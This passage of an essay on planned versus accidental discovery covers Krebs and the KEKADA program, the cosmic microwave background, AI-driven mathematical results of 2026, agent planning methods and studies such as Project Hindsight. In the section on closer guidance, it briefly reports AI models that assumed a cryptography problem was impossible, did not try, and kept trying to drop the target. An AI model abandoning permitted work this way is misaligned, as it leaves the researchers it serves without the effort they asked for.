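The biochemist Hans Krebs reacted to a surprise in much the same way as Dunbar's successful students, and historians can follow his work almost day by day. Animals dispose of surplus nitrogen by turning ammonia into urea, mainly in the liver, but in 1931 nobody knew the steps. Krebs arrived at Freiburg in April of that year, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives, after four years as an assistant to Otto Warburg in Berlin. In Warburg's laboratory he had learned to keep thin slices of tissue alive and measure their chemical reactions. Warburg had developed the technique for other purposes, and Krebs saw that he could use it to study how the liver makes urea.

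Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, added various substances to slices of liver and measured how much urea formed. In November 1931 they found that ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased how much urea the slices made from ammonia. According to the historian Frederic Holmes, who reconstructed the work from the notebooks, Krebs had not expected this effect and did not at first understand it. He tested whether related substances had the same effect, and asked whether ornithine was supplying the nitrogen in the urea.

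It was not, because a small amount of ornithine could help produce a large amount of urea. Ornithine was acting as a catalyst, a substance that takes part in a reaction without being used up. Biochemists already knew that an enzyme in the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea. If the liver could also turn ornithine back into arginine, the process would form a cycle. By the spring of 1932 Krebs had worked out the path:

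1. Ornithine, ammonia and carbon dioxide form citrulline and water.
2. Citrulline and more ammonia form arginine and water.
3. Arginine and water form ornithine and urea.

Adding the three steps together gives

2 ammonia + carbon dioxide → urea + water.

The last step returns the ornithine that the first step used, so ornithine disappears from the sum. Not everyone accepted the cycle at once. Paigen (1951) describes later experiments on whole livers in which Trowell confirmed the effect of ornithine but not that of citrulline. Trowell concluded that the normal mechanism was still unknown. Krebs criticised this work, and biochemists now accept the cycle.

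Krebs had named his goal in advance, but only as a question about which steps lead to urea. He did not know that the steps formed a cycle. After the surprise, he kept his goal but almost completely changed his choice of experiments.

### A program that follows surprises

Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon used Holmes's history to write KEKADA, a program that models how Krebs chose his experiments. In *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, Kulkarni and Simon (1990) describe it as a search through a space of hypotheses and a space of experiments, like the one Klahr and Dunbar proposed. The program starts with a surprising result and then repeats the following steps:

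1. It generates possible explanations and chooses one to test.
2. It proposes experiments and predicts the range in which each result should fall.
3. A user types in the results.
4. If a result falls within the range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and continues.
5. If a result falls outside the range, the program drops what it was doing and starts again with the new surprise.

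If the program predicts that urea will form at a rate between 2 and 10 units and the user enters 20, the program may try to make the effect larger, find out which ingredients are necessary, or test whether similar substances have the same effect.

One run begins with the surprise that ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney. KEKADA tests other amino acids and finds that they also produce ammonia. When it reaches glutamic acid, the yield of one product is unexpectedly low, so it adds arsenite, a poison, to block a possible side reaction. This unexpectedly increases the amount of ammonia as well, so the program generates the hypothesis that a separate reaction is using up ammonia. It combines ammonia with glutamic acid and obtains glutamine, a reaction that Krebs discovered in 1933. KEKADA was not given glutamine as a target and did not plan the route to it from ornithine.

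The program also rediscovered the urea cycle. In both cases it reached an important result by choosing sensible next experiments and changing direction after each surprise. These results seriously challenge the idea that a long chain of discoveries must come from a long plan.

Kulkarni and Simon took the program's strategies from the records of scientists' work, so some of its resemblance to Krebs is by design. They also gave it the first surprise and the relevant chemistry. Its success with other problems, including the structure of alcohol, shows that the strategies are not specific to urea. Still, Kulkarni and Simon say that the program would not make a good experimental scientist. Their earlier paper on the program, *The processes of scientific discovery*, acknowledges that the program does not capture the full detail of what Krebs did. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's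 *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* describes a later simulation based on the complete notebooks of both Krebs and Henseleit.

KEKADA also responds to surprises differently than Krebs did. When something unexpected happens, the program discards its previous goal. Krebs treated explaining the effect of ornithine as a subgoal of finding out how the liver makes urea. A program that discards its goals could abandon an important question just when a surprise had brought it close to an answer.

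### A model of a dish of neurons

Studies based on laboratory meetings or short experiments may miss work that develops over years. From the early 2000s, Nancy Nersessian, a cognitive scientist at Georgia Tech, and her colleagues observed several biomedical engineering laboratories for long periods. One group grew rat neurons in a dish fitted with electrodes and wanted the living network to learn. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish. The researchers regarded the bursts as noise and tried for a long time to suppress them.

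One member of the group then built a computer simulation of the dish so he could watch activity that the electrodes could not show. He noticed that the bursts spread in a limited number of patterns. The group developed a way to track these patterns, first in the simulation and then in the living dish, and used the bursts as signals to help train the network.

Building the simulation resembles the Wrights' decision to build a wind tunnel, in that it took a lot of work and was useful mainly for understanding something else. It also took longer sustained effort than anything Dunbar describes in a single meeting. But even here, the researcher had not planned the most important result, which was the discovery of patterns in the bursts.

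### How far ahead the biologists looked

The recordings show planning most clearly over a single experiment or a short series of experiments. Nearly a third of the analogies in Dunbar's sample helped someone design or fix an experiment. Fugelsang and colleagues found that when a result matched the prediction, scientists typically went on to the next step in a sequence they had been planning.

The biologists would have gained little from planning a long sequence of experiments in detail. Only 194 of the 417 results, or 46.5%, came out as predicted. If the results were independent, a plan that relied on three correct predictions in a row would work about one time in ten (0.465³ ≈ 0.10). The real odds were probably better, because many failures came from methods the scientists could correct, and a good plan allows for more than one result. Even so, a biologist who chose ten experiments in advance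 would have had to replace most of them.

The heads of the laboratories planned further ahead. Dunbar interviewed them about their plans for the coming year, and each had built a research programme around a difficult problem, with a mixture of risky and safer experiments. He attributes their success to this choice of problems and willingness to take risks, since they seemed to reason the same way during discoveries as during routine work. But he did not study less successful laboratories, so he cannot show that they chose worse problems. They may have had less money or found it harder to recruit good researchers.

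Dunbar's method probably also makes plans look shorter-term than they were. People at a weekly meeting discuss the latest results, while a director may be alone or writing a grant proposal when thinking about the next five years. The recordings contain only what people said aloud, in one field at one university. They are strong evidence that productive biologists replan constantly, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead the director was thinking.

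## The cosmic microwave background: a planned search and an accidental find

The biologists Dunbar studied mixed planned experiments and surprises so thoroughly that it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. The two are much easier to separate in the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, a faint radio glow left over from the early universe. In 1964, Robert Dicke's group at Princeton University had reasoned that the radiation might exist and was preparing to look for it. About 25 miles away, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had already picked it up with an antenna meant for satellite communication and were trying to eliminate the signal.

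### Why a hot early universe leaves a glow

The universe is expanding, so it must once have been much denser. If it was also very hot, intense radiation filled it. Dicke, Peebles and colleagues (1965), in *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation*, explained what would have happened next. At about 10 billion degrees, electrons would have been so plentiful that light could travel only a short way before something absorbed it. The radiation would quickly have taken on a black-body spectrum, whose formula Planck found in 1900. Expansion then stretches every wavelength by the same factor, which keeps the shape of the spectrum but halves the temperature each time distances double. Because the radiation filled all of space, it should still be arriving from every direction.

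The density of matter falls with the cube of distance, so

temperature now = temperature then × (density now ÷ density then)^(1/3).

Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman made the first estimate of this kind in 1948, while working with George Gamow on how the elements formed. In a cold, dense beginning, nuclear reactions would have used up all the hydrogen. Gamow saw that hot radiation would prevent this by breaking up the first compound nuclei until the temperature fell to about a billion degrees. Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the hot Big Bang*, reconstructs the densities that Alpher and Herman probably used, in grams per cubic centimetre:

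10⁹ × (10⁻³⁰ ÷ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶)^(1/3) ≈ 5.9 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero).

They published a figure of about 5 kelvin, and the modern value is 2.725. The match was partly luck, since the early density printed in their paper would give 19 kelvin. They were also wrong about how most elements formed. But they had shown that a measurement made today could test a theory about the first few minutes of the universe.

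### The search at Princeton

Dicke's group didn't know about this estimate. Dicke had switched to studying gravity in mid-career, in the 1950s, and according to Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, he was systematically looking for experiments that could put the subject on a firmer basis. He favoured a universe that expands and contracts in endless cycles. In such a universe, stars would make heavy elements in every cycle, yet the oldest stars contain very little of them, so something would have to break these elements down before the next cycle starts. A temperature above 10 billion degrees would break them down, and Dicke realised that radiation from such a hot phase might still be detectable.

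He suggested that James Peebles, a young theorist in the group, work out the consequences. Peter Roll and David Wilkinson built the receiver. They chose a wavelength of 3 centimetres because the atmosphere absorbs too much at much shorter wavelengths and the Milky Way emits too much at longer ones. At 3 centimetres, they expected the Milky Way and other galaxies to contribute no more than 0.005 kelvin. This was goal-directed planning, with the work divided among four people. The plan is also unusually well documented, because Peebles had described the idea and the planned experiment in a preprint before anyone in the group heard about the noise at Bell Laboratories.

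### The noise at Holmdel

Penzias and Wilson also had a plan, but for a different measurement. In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (Wilson, 1978), Wilson explains that this plan grew out of a problem with his doctoral thesis, a radio map of the Milky Way. Radio astronomers usually point a telescope at a source, then at the sky beside it, and subtract one reading from the other. This removes noise from the receiver, the air and the ground, but also any radiation that is the same in both directions. Wilson therefore could not measure the halo, a weak radio glow that seemed to surround the galaxy. To measure it, he needed to account for every source of noise in his equipment.

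Bell Laboratories had an almost ideal antenna for this, a 20-foot horn built in 1960 to receive signals bounced off the Echo satellite. Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature of a resistor that would produce the same power. An antenna equally sensitive in all directions would pick up about 150 kelvin of noise from the ground, but the horn picked up less than 0.05 kelvin. By 1963 the satellite project no longer needed the horn. Penzias built a reference source cooled by liquid helium to about 5 kelvin, and Wilson built a switch that connected the receiver to either the antenna or the reference.

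They intended to measure the halo at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. They would first observe at 7.35 centimetres, where the halo should contribute less than 0.1 kelvin, to check that they found nothing. This reading was useful mainly as preparation for the later one, which makes it as clear a subgoal as any in the Wrights' work. The atmosphere and the antenna together should have given 3.3 kelvin, but the first record showed about 7.5. WKNO FM's *Big Bang's Ripples* (2014) dates the first observation to 20 May 1964.

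Penzias and Wilson went through the possible causes.

| Suspected source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Tip the antenna from overhead towards the horizon | The noise rose as it should for an atmosphere of 2.2 to 2.4 kelvin |
| Man-made noise | Point the antenna at New York City | No sign of it |
| Milky Way | Extrapolate from longer wavelengths | About 0.02 kelvin |
| Pigeon droppings in the horn | Evict the pigeons and clean up | A small reduction |
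| Riveted joints | Cover them with aluminium tape | Little or no change |
| Something in the solar system | Wait while the Earth moves round the sun | No change in almost a year |
| Particles from a 1962 nuclear explosion | Wait for them to disperse | No change in almost a year |
| Ground | Move a transmitter around the antenna | Less than 0.1 kelvin |

The first test works because an antenna tipped 60 degrees from the vertical receives radiation through twice as much air. If the atmosphere had produced all the unexplained noise as well as its expected share, tipping the antenna that far would have added nearly 6 kelvin. Radiation from beyond the atmosphere would have stayed the same. Dicke, who planned the search, had published this method in 1946, so the accidental finders were using one of his techniques.

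Penzias and Wilson worked on the noise less single-mindedly than the table suggests. Wilson says that for some time they left the problem unsolved and made measurements that it did not affect. They did not tape the joints until the spring of 1965. But they had to understand the noise before they could measure the halo. *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature* (Penzias and Wilson, 1965) reports a total of 6.7 kelvin. Subtracting 2.3 for the atmosphere and 0.9 for the antenna left an excess of 3.5 kelvin, with an uncertainty of 1.0.

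### The telephone call

Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke, a radio astronomer, during a conversation about other things. Burke knew of Peebles's work. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Peebles had been sending his unpublished paper to experts, including Burke, for comment. Accounts agree that Burke was the link between Penzias and Dicke, but they differ on who made the call and who sent the preprint. Wilson says that Penzias telephoned Dicke, who sent him the preprint, while Durrer (2015), in *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, says that Burke sent it. According to *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background*, Dicke made the call.

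Dicke, Roll and Wilkinson visited Holmdel and were soon convinced. Durrer reports that Penzias suggested a joint paper and Dicke declined, so the groups published separate letters side by side in the *Astrophysical Journal*. Penzias and Wilson left the cosmology to the Princeton group, apart from one sentence calling that group's account a possible explanation. They thought their measurement might last longer than the theory.

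They did add a useful argument against ordinary radio sources, whose noise increases at least as fast as the square of the wavelength. Such a source giving 3.5 kelvin at 7.35 centimetres would give about 350 kelvin at 74 centimetres, but astronomers in Cambridge had already surveyed the sky at that wavelength and found places as cold as 16 kelvin.

The result fit poorly with the idea that had started the Princeton search. Dicke and his colleagues calculated that, if general relativity was correct, a temperature as low as 3.5 kelvin implied too little matter for the universe ever to collapse again. To keep the theory of endless cycles, they had to propose something extra, such as a new field or an enormous excess of neutrinos. Dicke's goal, like Cade's with lithium, held up better than his reason for pursuing it.

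### Earlier chances

Several people had come close to the discovery before 1965.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew McKellar, 1941 | A temperature of 2.3 kelvin in space | A theory to connect it with |
| Dicke, 1946 | A suitable receiver | A reason to look |
| Alpher and Herman, 1948 | A prediction | An instrument, or contact with someone who had one |
| Edward Ohm, 1961 | The Bell horn and 3.3 kelvin of excess noise | A precise reference source and a reason to pursue the excess |
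| Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, 1964 | A prediction and Ohm's paper | Contact with Bell Laboratories |

McKellar inferred from the starlight absorbed by cyanogen molecules that something was warming them slightly. Astronomers now know it was the background radiation. He wrote that the temperature he calculated had "only a very restricted meaning", and a standard textbook repeated both the number and the caution. Jodrell Bank's *Discovery of the CMB* adds that another astronomer thought the temperature agreed very well with the known energy of starlight. In fact, starlight would give a temperature of only about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin at the wavelength that matters. But having that explanation probably made McKellar's result less interesting.

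In a 1950 review quoted by Peebles, Fred Hoyle objected that Gamow's universe would be much hotter than McKellar's measurement allowed. Hoyle had both halves of the discovery, but he supported the rival steady state theory, in which the universe has no hot beginning, and he used the measurement as evidence against Gamow's theory. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) is therefore not quite right in saying that nobody connected McKellar's result with Gamow's theory until after 1965.

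*The Cosmic Microwave Background*, a later review, notes that Alpher and Herman did not suggest anyone could detect the radiation with existing technology. Over the next decade, Gamow's group gave estimates of its temperature from 3 to 50 kelvin. According to *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007), Alpher and Herman raised the possibility of a search only in private. Yet two years before their prediction, Dicke had reported an upper limit of 20 kelvin, using a receiver he had built to study water vapour. Wilkinson later said that Dicke could have found the radiation with that receiver.

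The engineers at Bell Laboratories were the least likely to follow up an anomaly of this size. They wanted to know whether their receivers were quiet enough for satellite signals, and the receivers were quiet enough. Ohm's excess was smaller than his experimental error, so he had no good reason to treat it as important. An earlier Bell team had attributed 2 kelvin of noise to the ground, which Wilson considers too much.

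Doroshkevich and Novikov came closest. Their group in the Soviet Union, led by Yakov Zel'dovich, was studying the consequences of a hot beginning. They calculated how much radiation galaxies should produce and showed that even a 1-kelvin background would stand out against it at radio wavelengths. Europhysics News (1979) reports that they also picked out the 20-foot horn. But they misread Ohm's paper and concluded that the background was close to zero. Zel'dovich even used the same paper to argue against the hot Big Bang. They had a goal, had identified the right instrument and had a measurement that agreed with the theory, but apparently they had nobody at Bell Laboratories to explain Ohm's numbers to them.

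### Whether the accident was necessary

Kellermann and colleagues use this case to argue that astronomers should build powerful, flexible instruments and not judge proposals only by their expected results. They say theory played no part in what Penzias and Wilson found. This is true of the detection, but planning does not have to involve testing a theory. Penzias and Wilson expected their planned measurement at 7.35 centimetres to show zero background, which is why 3.5 kelvin stood out.

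Their plan doesn't fully explain the quality of their equipment, however. Penzias (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls making the reference source as good as he could electrically, and says it turned out "much better than we thought we needed". A planner who chose the cheapest equipment adequate for studying the halo might have built something worse. The habit of careful workmanship had a benefit that nobody had foreseen.

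The planned search would probably have succeeded soon afterwards without the accidental find; a delay of a year or two seems more likely than one of ten. Roll and Wilkinson had already built their receiver when the letters went to press in May 1965, and in December they obtained 3.0 ± 0.5 kelvin. They finished the work expecting about 3 kelvin, however, so their result isn't a clean test of whether they would have recognized the signal on their own. Without the news from Holmdel, they would have been looking for something nearer the 10 kelvin in Peebles's preprint, and the real signal was slightly weaker than the noise they expected from the atmosphere. They might have needed months to convince themselves, as Penzias and Wilson did. But they were measuring at a good wavelength and already knew what an unexplained remainder could mean.

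It is less clear how long Penzias and Wilson's result would have gone unexplained without Princeton. McKellar's figure went unexplained for 24 years. Theirs was much harder to dismiss, and Zel'dovich's group was looking for such a number, so someone would probably have made the connection sooner. Until then, Penzias and Wilson would have continued to treat the signal as a fault in their antenna.

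## How AI systems made discoveries in 2026

The main AI discoveries of 2026 are only months old, whereas historians have had sixty years to work out who knew what about the microwave background in 1964. The companies behind the AI discoveries have also published far more about the results than about how their systems reached them. The largest case is a proof about the motion of fluids that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. It settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each in 2000.

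### A vortex that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup. The official problem has four versions. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force. C and D state that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A proof of any one of them settles the problem.

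OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) proves C and D. The equation gives the force needed to produce any chosen flow, so the proof starts with a flow that blows up and arranges for the force to stay smooth. The flow is a spinning column of fluid that gets thinner and faster. Its size and speed depend on τ, the time left before the blowup, and on a constant h between 0 and 1/100.

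| Property of the column | Proportional to | When τ falls a millionfold, if h = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | About 1,000 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | About 930 times smaller |
| Speed of rotation | τ^(−1/2 − h) | About 1,070 times greater |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | About 810 times smaller |

The energy falls because the column's volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. But in the ring where the column meets the calmer fluid around it, the outside force required would become infinite too. The proof fixes this by adding pulses, which are small oscillations that grow by taking energy from the surrounding flow. The pulses move momentum to where it is needed, so the outside force doesn't have to.

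This looks like means-ends analysis, with the ring as the obstacle and the pulses as the way to remove it. But a finished proof gives the steps in logical order, and the agents may have found them in a different order. Four days after the release, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that OpenAI had supplied an answer but not yet a proof that mathematicians could understand and build on. This may have been too harsh, since OpenAI's paper does include a physical explanation and a long outline, but even a clear proof need not show how anyone found it.

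### What people decided and what the agents did

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group.

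| Decision or task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the problems | Staff |
| Choose between proving smoothness and proving blowup | Staff gave each version to separate groups |
| Try easier problems as well | Staff |
| Solve one of these, blowup for a fluid without viscosity (the Euler equations) | Nearly 100 agents, in about 50 hours |
| Move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler proof | Staff |
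| Explore different approaches | Agents, with encouragement from staff |
| Collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on | Staff, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex |
| Find the proof | A group of about 10,000 agents |
| Translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step | Another model, GPT-6 Astra, in 17 hours |

People had set an exact goal, and staff also decided where to concentrate effort. They planned to try many problems and pursue whichever one showed progress, and they chose Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result surprised them. The Euler proof was therefore more like a trial that turned out to be useful preparation than like the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, which they built for a later aeroplane.

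The agents finished 88 hours after the first of them started. Many of the 10,000 agents joined only after the Euler proof, which took about 50 hours, so they could have worked on Navier–Stokes for at most about 38 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

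### Where the method came from

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years developing a way to make fluids blow up under an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao explains their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). They start with a smooth flow and the force that produces it. They then add a much finer ripple, which makes the flow more violent but needs only a tiny change in the force, and repeat this with finer and finer ripples. If the changes in the force shrink fast enough, the final flow blows up and the force stays smooth. By 2023 the pair had produced blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force, which the official problem does not allow.

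Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used several AI models to extend the method. By 22 August 2026 they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had not published it when OpenAI began its effort.

Buckmaster suspected a connection when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else using one. Scientific American reports that he alleged OpenAI began using a force after learning of the pair's work. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts and got no answer. He stressed that he had not seen the proof and was not accusing anyone.

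OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, but it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science quotes Bubeck's statement to Wired that OpenAI did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. That statement covers what staff gave the agents, but not what the model may have learned in training. The agents also had a simpler reason to consider a force, because OpenAI had given some of the groups versions C and D, which both allow one.

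How much the agents owed to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is less clear. Quanta Magazine says that both AI efforts relied heavily on the pair's work, and Scientific American also credits the pair with the approach. OpenAI's paper does not mention them in its history of the problem, but the agents could read the internet and may have used the idea anyway. The two constructions differ. In the pair's layered method, no layer blows up on its own, and the blowup comes from adding infinitely many of them. In OpenAI's proof, the central column blows up by itself, and the oscillations keep the force smooth.

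The rumour probably mattered too. News that someone has solved a problem gives other people some assurance that a solution exists, which Kuhn considered a feature of puzzles. Tao wrote afterwards that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the people who started the work have finished.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is stronger than proving blowup with a smooth force, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes experts expected. A computer first finds an approximate solution that looks the same each time you zoom in by a certain factor. A rigorous argument then shows that an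 exact solution lies nearby. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI, but the overall plan came from the field, much as Perelman's came from Hamilton.

### Projects with closer guidance

In some other projects, people steered the model more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms. Previously it had found only mistakes in how programmers used them. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' prompts in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The researchers complained that the models assumed the problem was impossible and did not try. They also repeatedly refused to let Claude switch to other targets, which kept it working on a goal it would otherwise have dropped.

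People also supplied much of the method in a protein design project. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude up to 48 hours to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, the instructions were roughly 16,000 words long, and Claude used established design programs.

### How research agents plan

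Developers mostly use three methods to organise an AI system's research, and often combine them.

In task decomposition, one agent divides a problem into parts and gives them to other agents. Edison did something similar with his staff. It requires a prediction that solving the parts will solve the whole. Giving many agents the same problem and asking for different approaches is not decomposition, because each agent still has to solve the whole problem. OpenAI says it assigned its agents to different versions of the problem and to different approaches. It does not say whether the agents also divided the proof into lemmas, though it would be surprising if 10,000 agents had not.

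In tree search, a system keeps a branching record of attempts, scores them, and chooses which to extend. A chess program's tree consists of positions that have not happened yet, so searching it means looking ahead. In research systems such as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the branches are mostly experiments the system has already run. The system can return to an earlier branch when a later one fails, but this requires much less looking ahead than chess does.

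Evolutionary methods need even less planning. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a collection of computer programs, uses a language model to change some of the better ones, tests the results and keeps those that do well. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best general method, known since 1969, took 49. AlphaEvolve's search is hill-climbing with a population of candidates, so it is less likely to get stuck than a search that keeps only one.

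Evolution of this kind works best when a computer can score every attempt. A partial proof of blowup has no obvious score, so someone or something had to judge which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing. In the Navier–Stokes project, staff and Codex did some of this judging when they pooled the groups' best ideas, and the agents must have done some too.

In all three methods, the model may also plan while it writes a single proposal, so the outer procedure is poor evidence of how far ahead the whole system plans.

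### Task length and planning horizon

The evaluation organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so the model's own speed doesn't affect the figure. METR times people on a set of tasks, tests models on the same set, and fits a curve to the models' success rates. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 10% of hundred-hour tasks, its time horizon is ten hours. The figure measures task completion, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of planning.

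In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that the best model of the time could complete tasks that take people about an hour, with a 50% success rate. It found that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have improved a great deal since the paper came out.

A model's time horizon can grow without its planning horizon growing. Suppose each step of a task becomes obvious once the previous one is done, and a single mistake ruins the task. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 69-step task about half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At 99.9%, it will complete a 693-step task about half the time. Its time horizon is then ten times longer, but it still looks only one step ahead. A short puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, on the other hand, can require a move that makes sense only because of a later one. Planning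 often helps with long tasks, so the two horizons probably grow together to some extent, but METR's figure doesn't measure how much.

### Planning or broad search

A large enough search can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to. If each independent attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. The Navier–Stokes agents were not independent, since they sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the contents of those messages. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models write), or about 48,000 per message, so the messages may be only a small part of their reasoning.

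The most useful evidence would be a dated record of an agent proving a result before it had any use and explaining what it was meant for, as Edison's notebooks do for high resistance. It would also help to know how many groups tried similar ideas and failed. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian author, objects that the OpenAI paper names only the company as its author, so readers cannot separate the contributions of earlier mathematicians, staff and agents.

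Even less is recorded about how Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November. The proof is an enormous Lean file. Tao reported on 20 November that mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy, so they could not yet tell how the model had arrived at it.

Anthropic has given more detail about a smaller result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. The first attempt looks like a broad search and the second like a more organised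 one. That suggests breadth alone was not enough, but the second attempt also explored each idea in much more depth, so the organisation may not have made the difference. Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result, published in an appendix, needs the same caution as a scientist's memoir.

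## How often discoveries were planned: counts across many cases

The cases of Edison, Wiles and Einstein show that people can plan discoveries, but not how often they do. All three are famous because they succeeded, and a scientist who pursues one goal for years makes a better story than one who improves a measurement. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to estimate how often discoveries are planned by applying the same rule to hundreds of results. Government agencies paid for the first large attempts because they wanted to know which kind of research to support.

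### Tracing inventions back to research

In 1965 the US Department of Defense asked what its research had contributed to its weapons. The resulting study, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covered 20 recent systems, including missiles, naval mines and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists looked for knowledge that each system used and its predecessor had not, then traced it back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events and could have found more if they had allowed more than about three months for each system.

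Of the events, 91% were classified as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research done only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3%, or about two events. Nearly 95% of the events came from a recognised defence need, but only 61% came from work aimed at a requirement of a specific system. The 61% figure is the better guide to planning, since an engineer may look for a better rocket fuel because the armed forces want one, without having a particular missile in mind.

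Even with a specific system in mind, planners often misjudged what they would need. Work on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport started after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed that it did not. About 41% of Lance's events came after its development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. Like the Wrights, the designers had a precise goal and found out along the way what else they had to invent.

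TRACES, a study published in 1968 by the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Investigators traced five innovations to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites, and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. They called research "non-mission" if the researcher wanted knowledge for its own sake and "mission-oriented" if it served a particular application. About 70% of the events in these histories were non-mission research, 20% mission-oriented research, and 10% development.

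One reason for the disagreement is how far back each study went. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A weapon designed in 1960 could therefore use directed research from after 1945 that the teams would count, but an undirected discovery that took 20 years to become useful would date from around 1940, too early to be counted.

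The dates in TRACES give an estimate of how much it matters how far back the investigators looked. About 70% of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. The table starts with 100 events, leaves out the 10 development events, and shows how many of the other 90 would remain if the investigators had looked back fewer years.

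| Limit on looking back | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events | Non-mission share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| 30 years | 49 | 15.6 | 76% |
| 20 years | 21 | 12.4 | 63% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 7.6 | 58% |

A shorter limit removes most of the non-mission research, but most of what remains is still non-mission, so the limit can't explain why the Hindsight teams found almost none. Their definition probably explains more, because they counted research as undirected only if it did not clearly belong to a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. Curiosity-driven physics research inside a missile programme could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES.

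The Hindsight teams also left out everything a weapon had in common with its predecessor, including textbook physics. Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, acknowledged in the final report that people who knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. The choice of examples also matters, because five innovations are a very small sample and weapons may depend less on recent science than an electron microscope does.

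### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known medical study of this kind in 1976. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), they aimed to analyse the sequence of discoveries that led to the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. They found that 41% of the 529 key articles they selected were not clinically oriented when the researchers did the work, and that 62% reported basic research.

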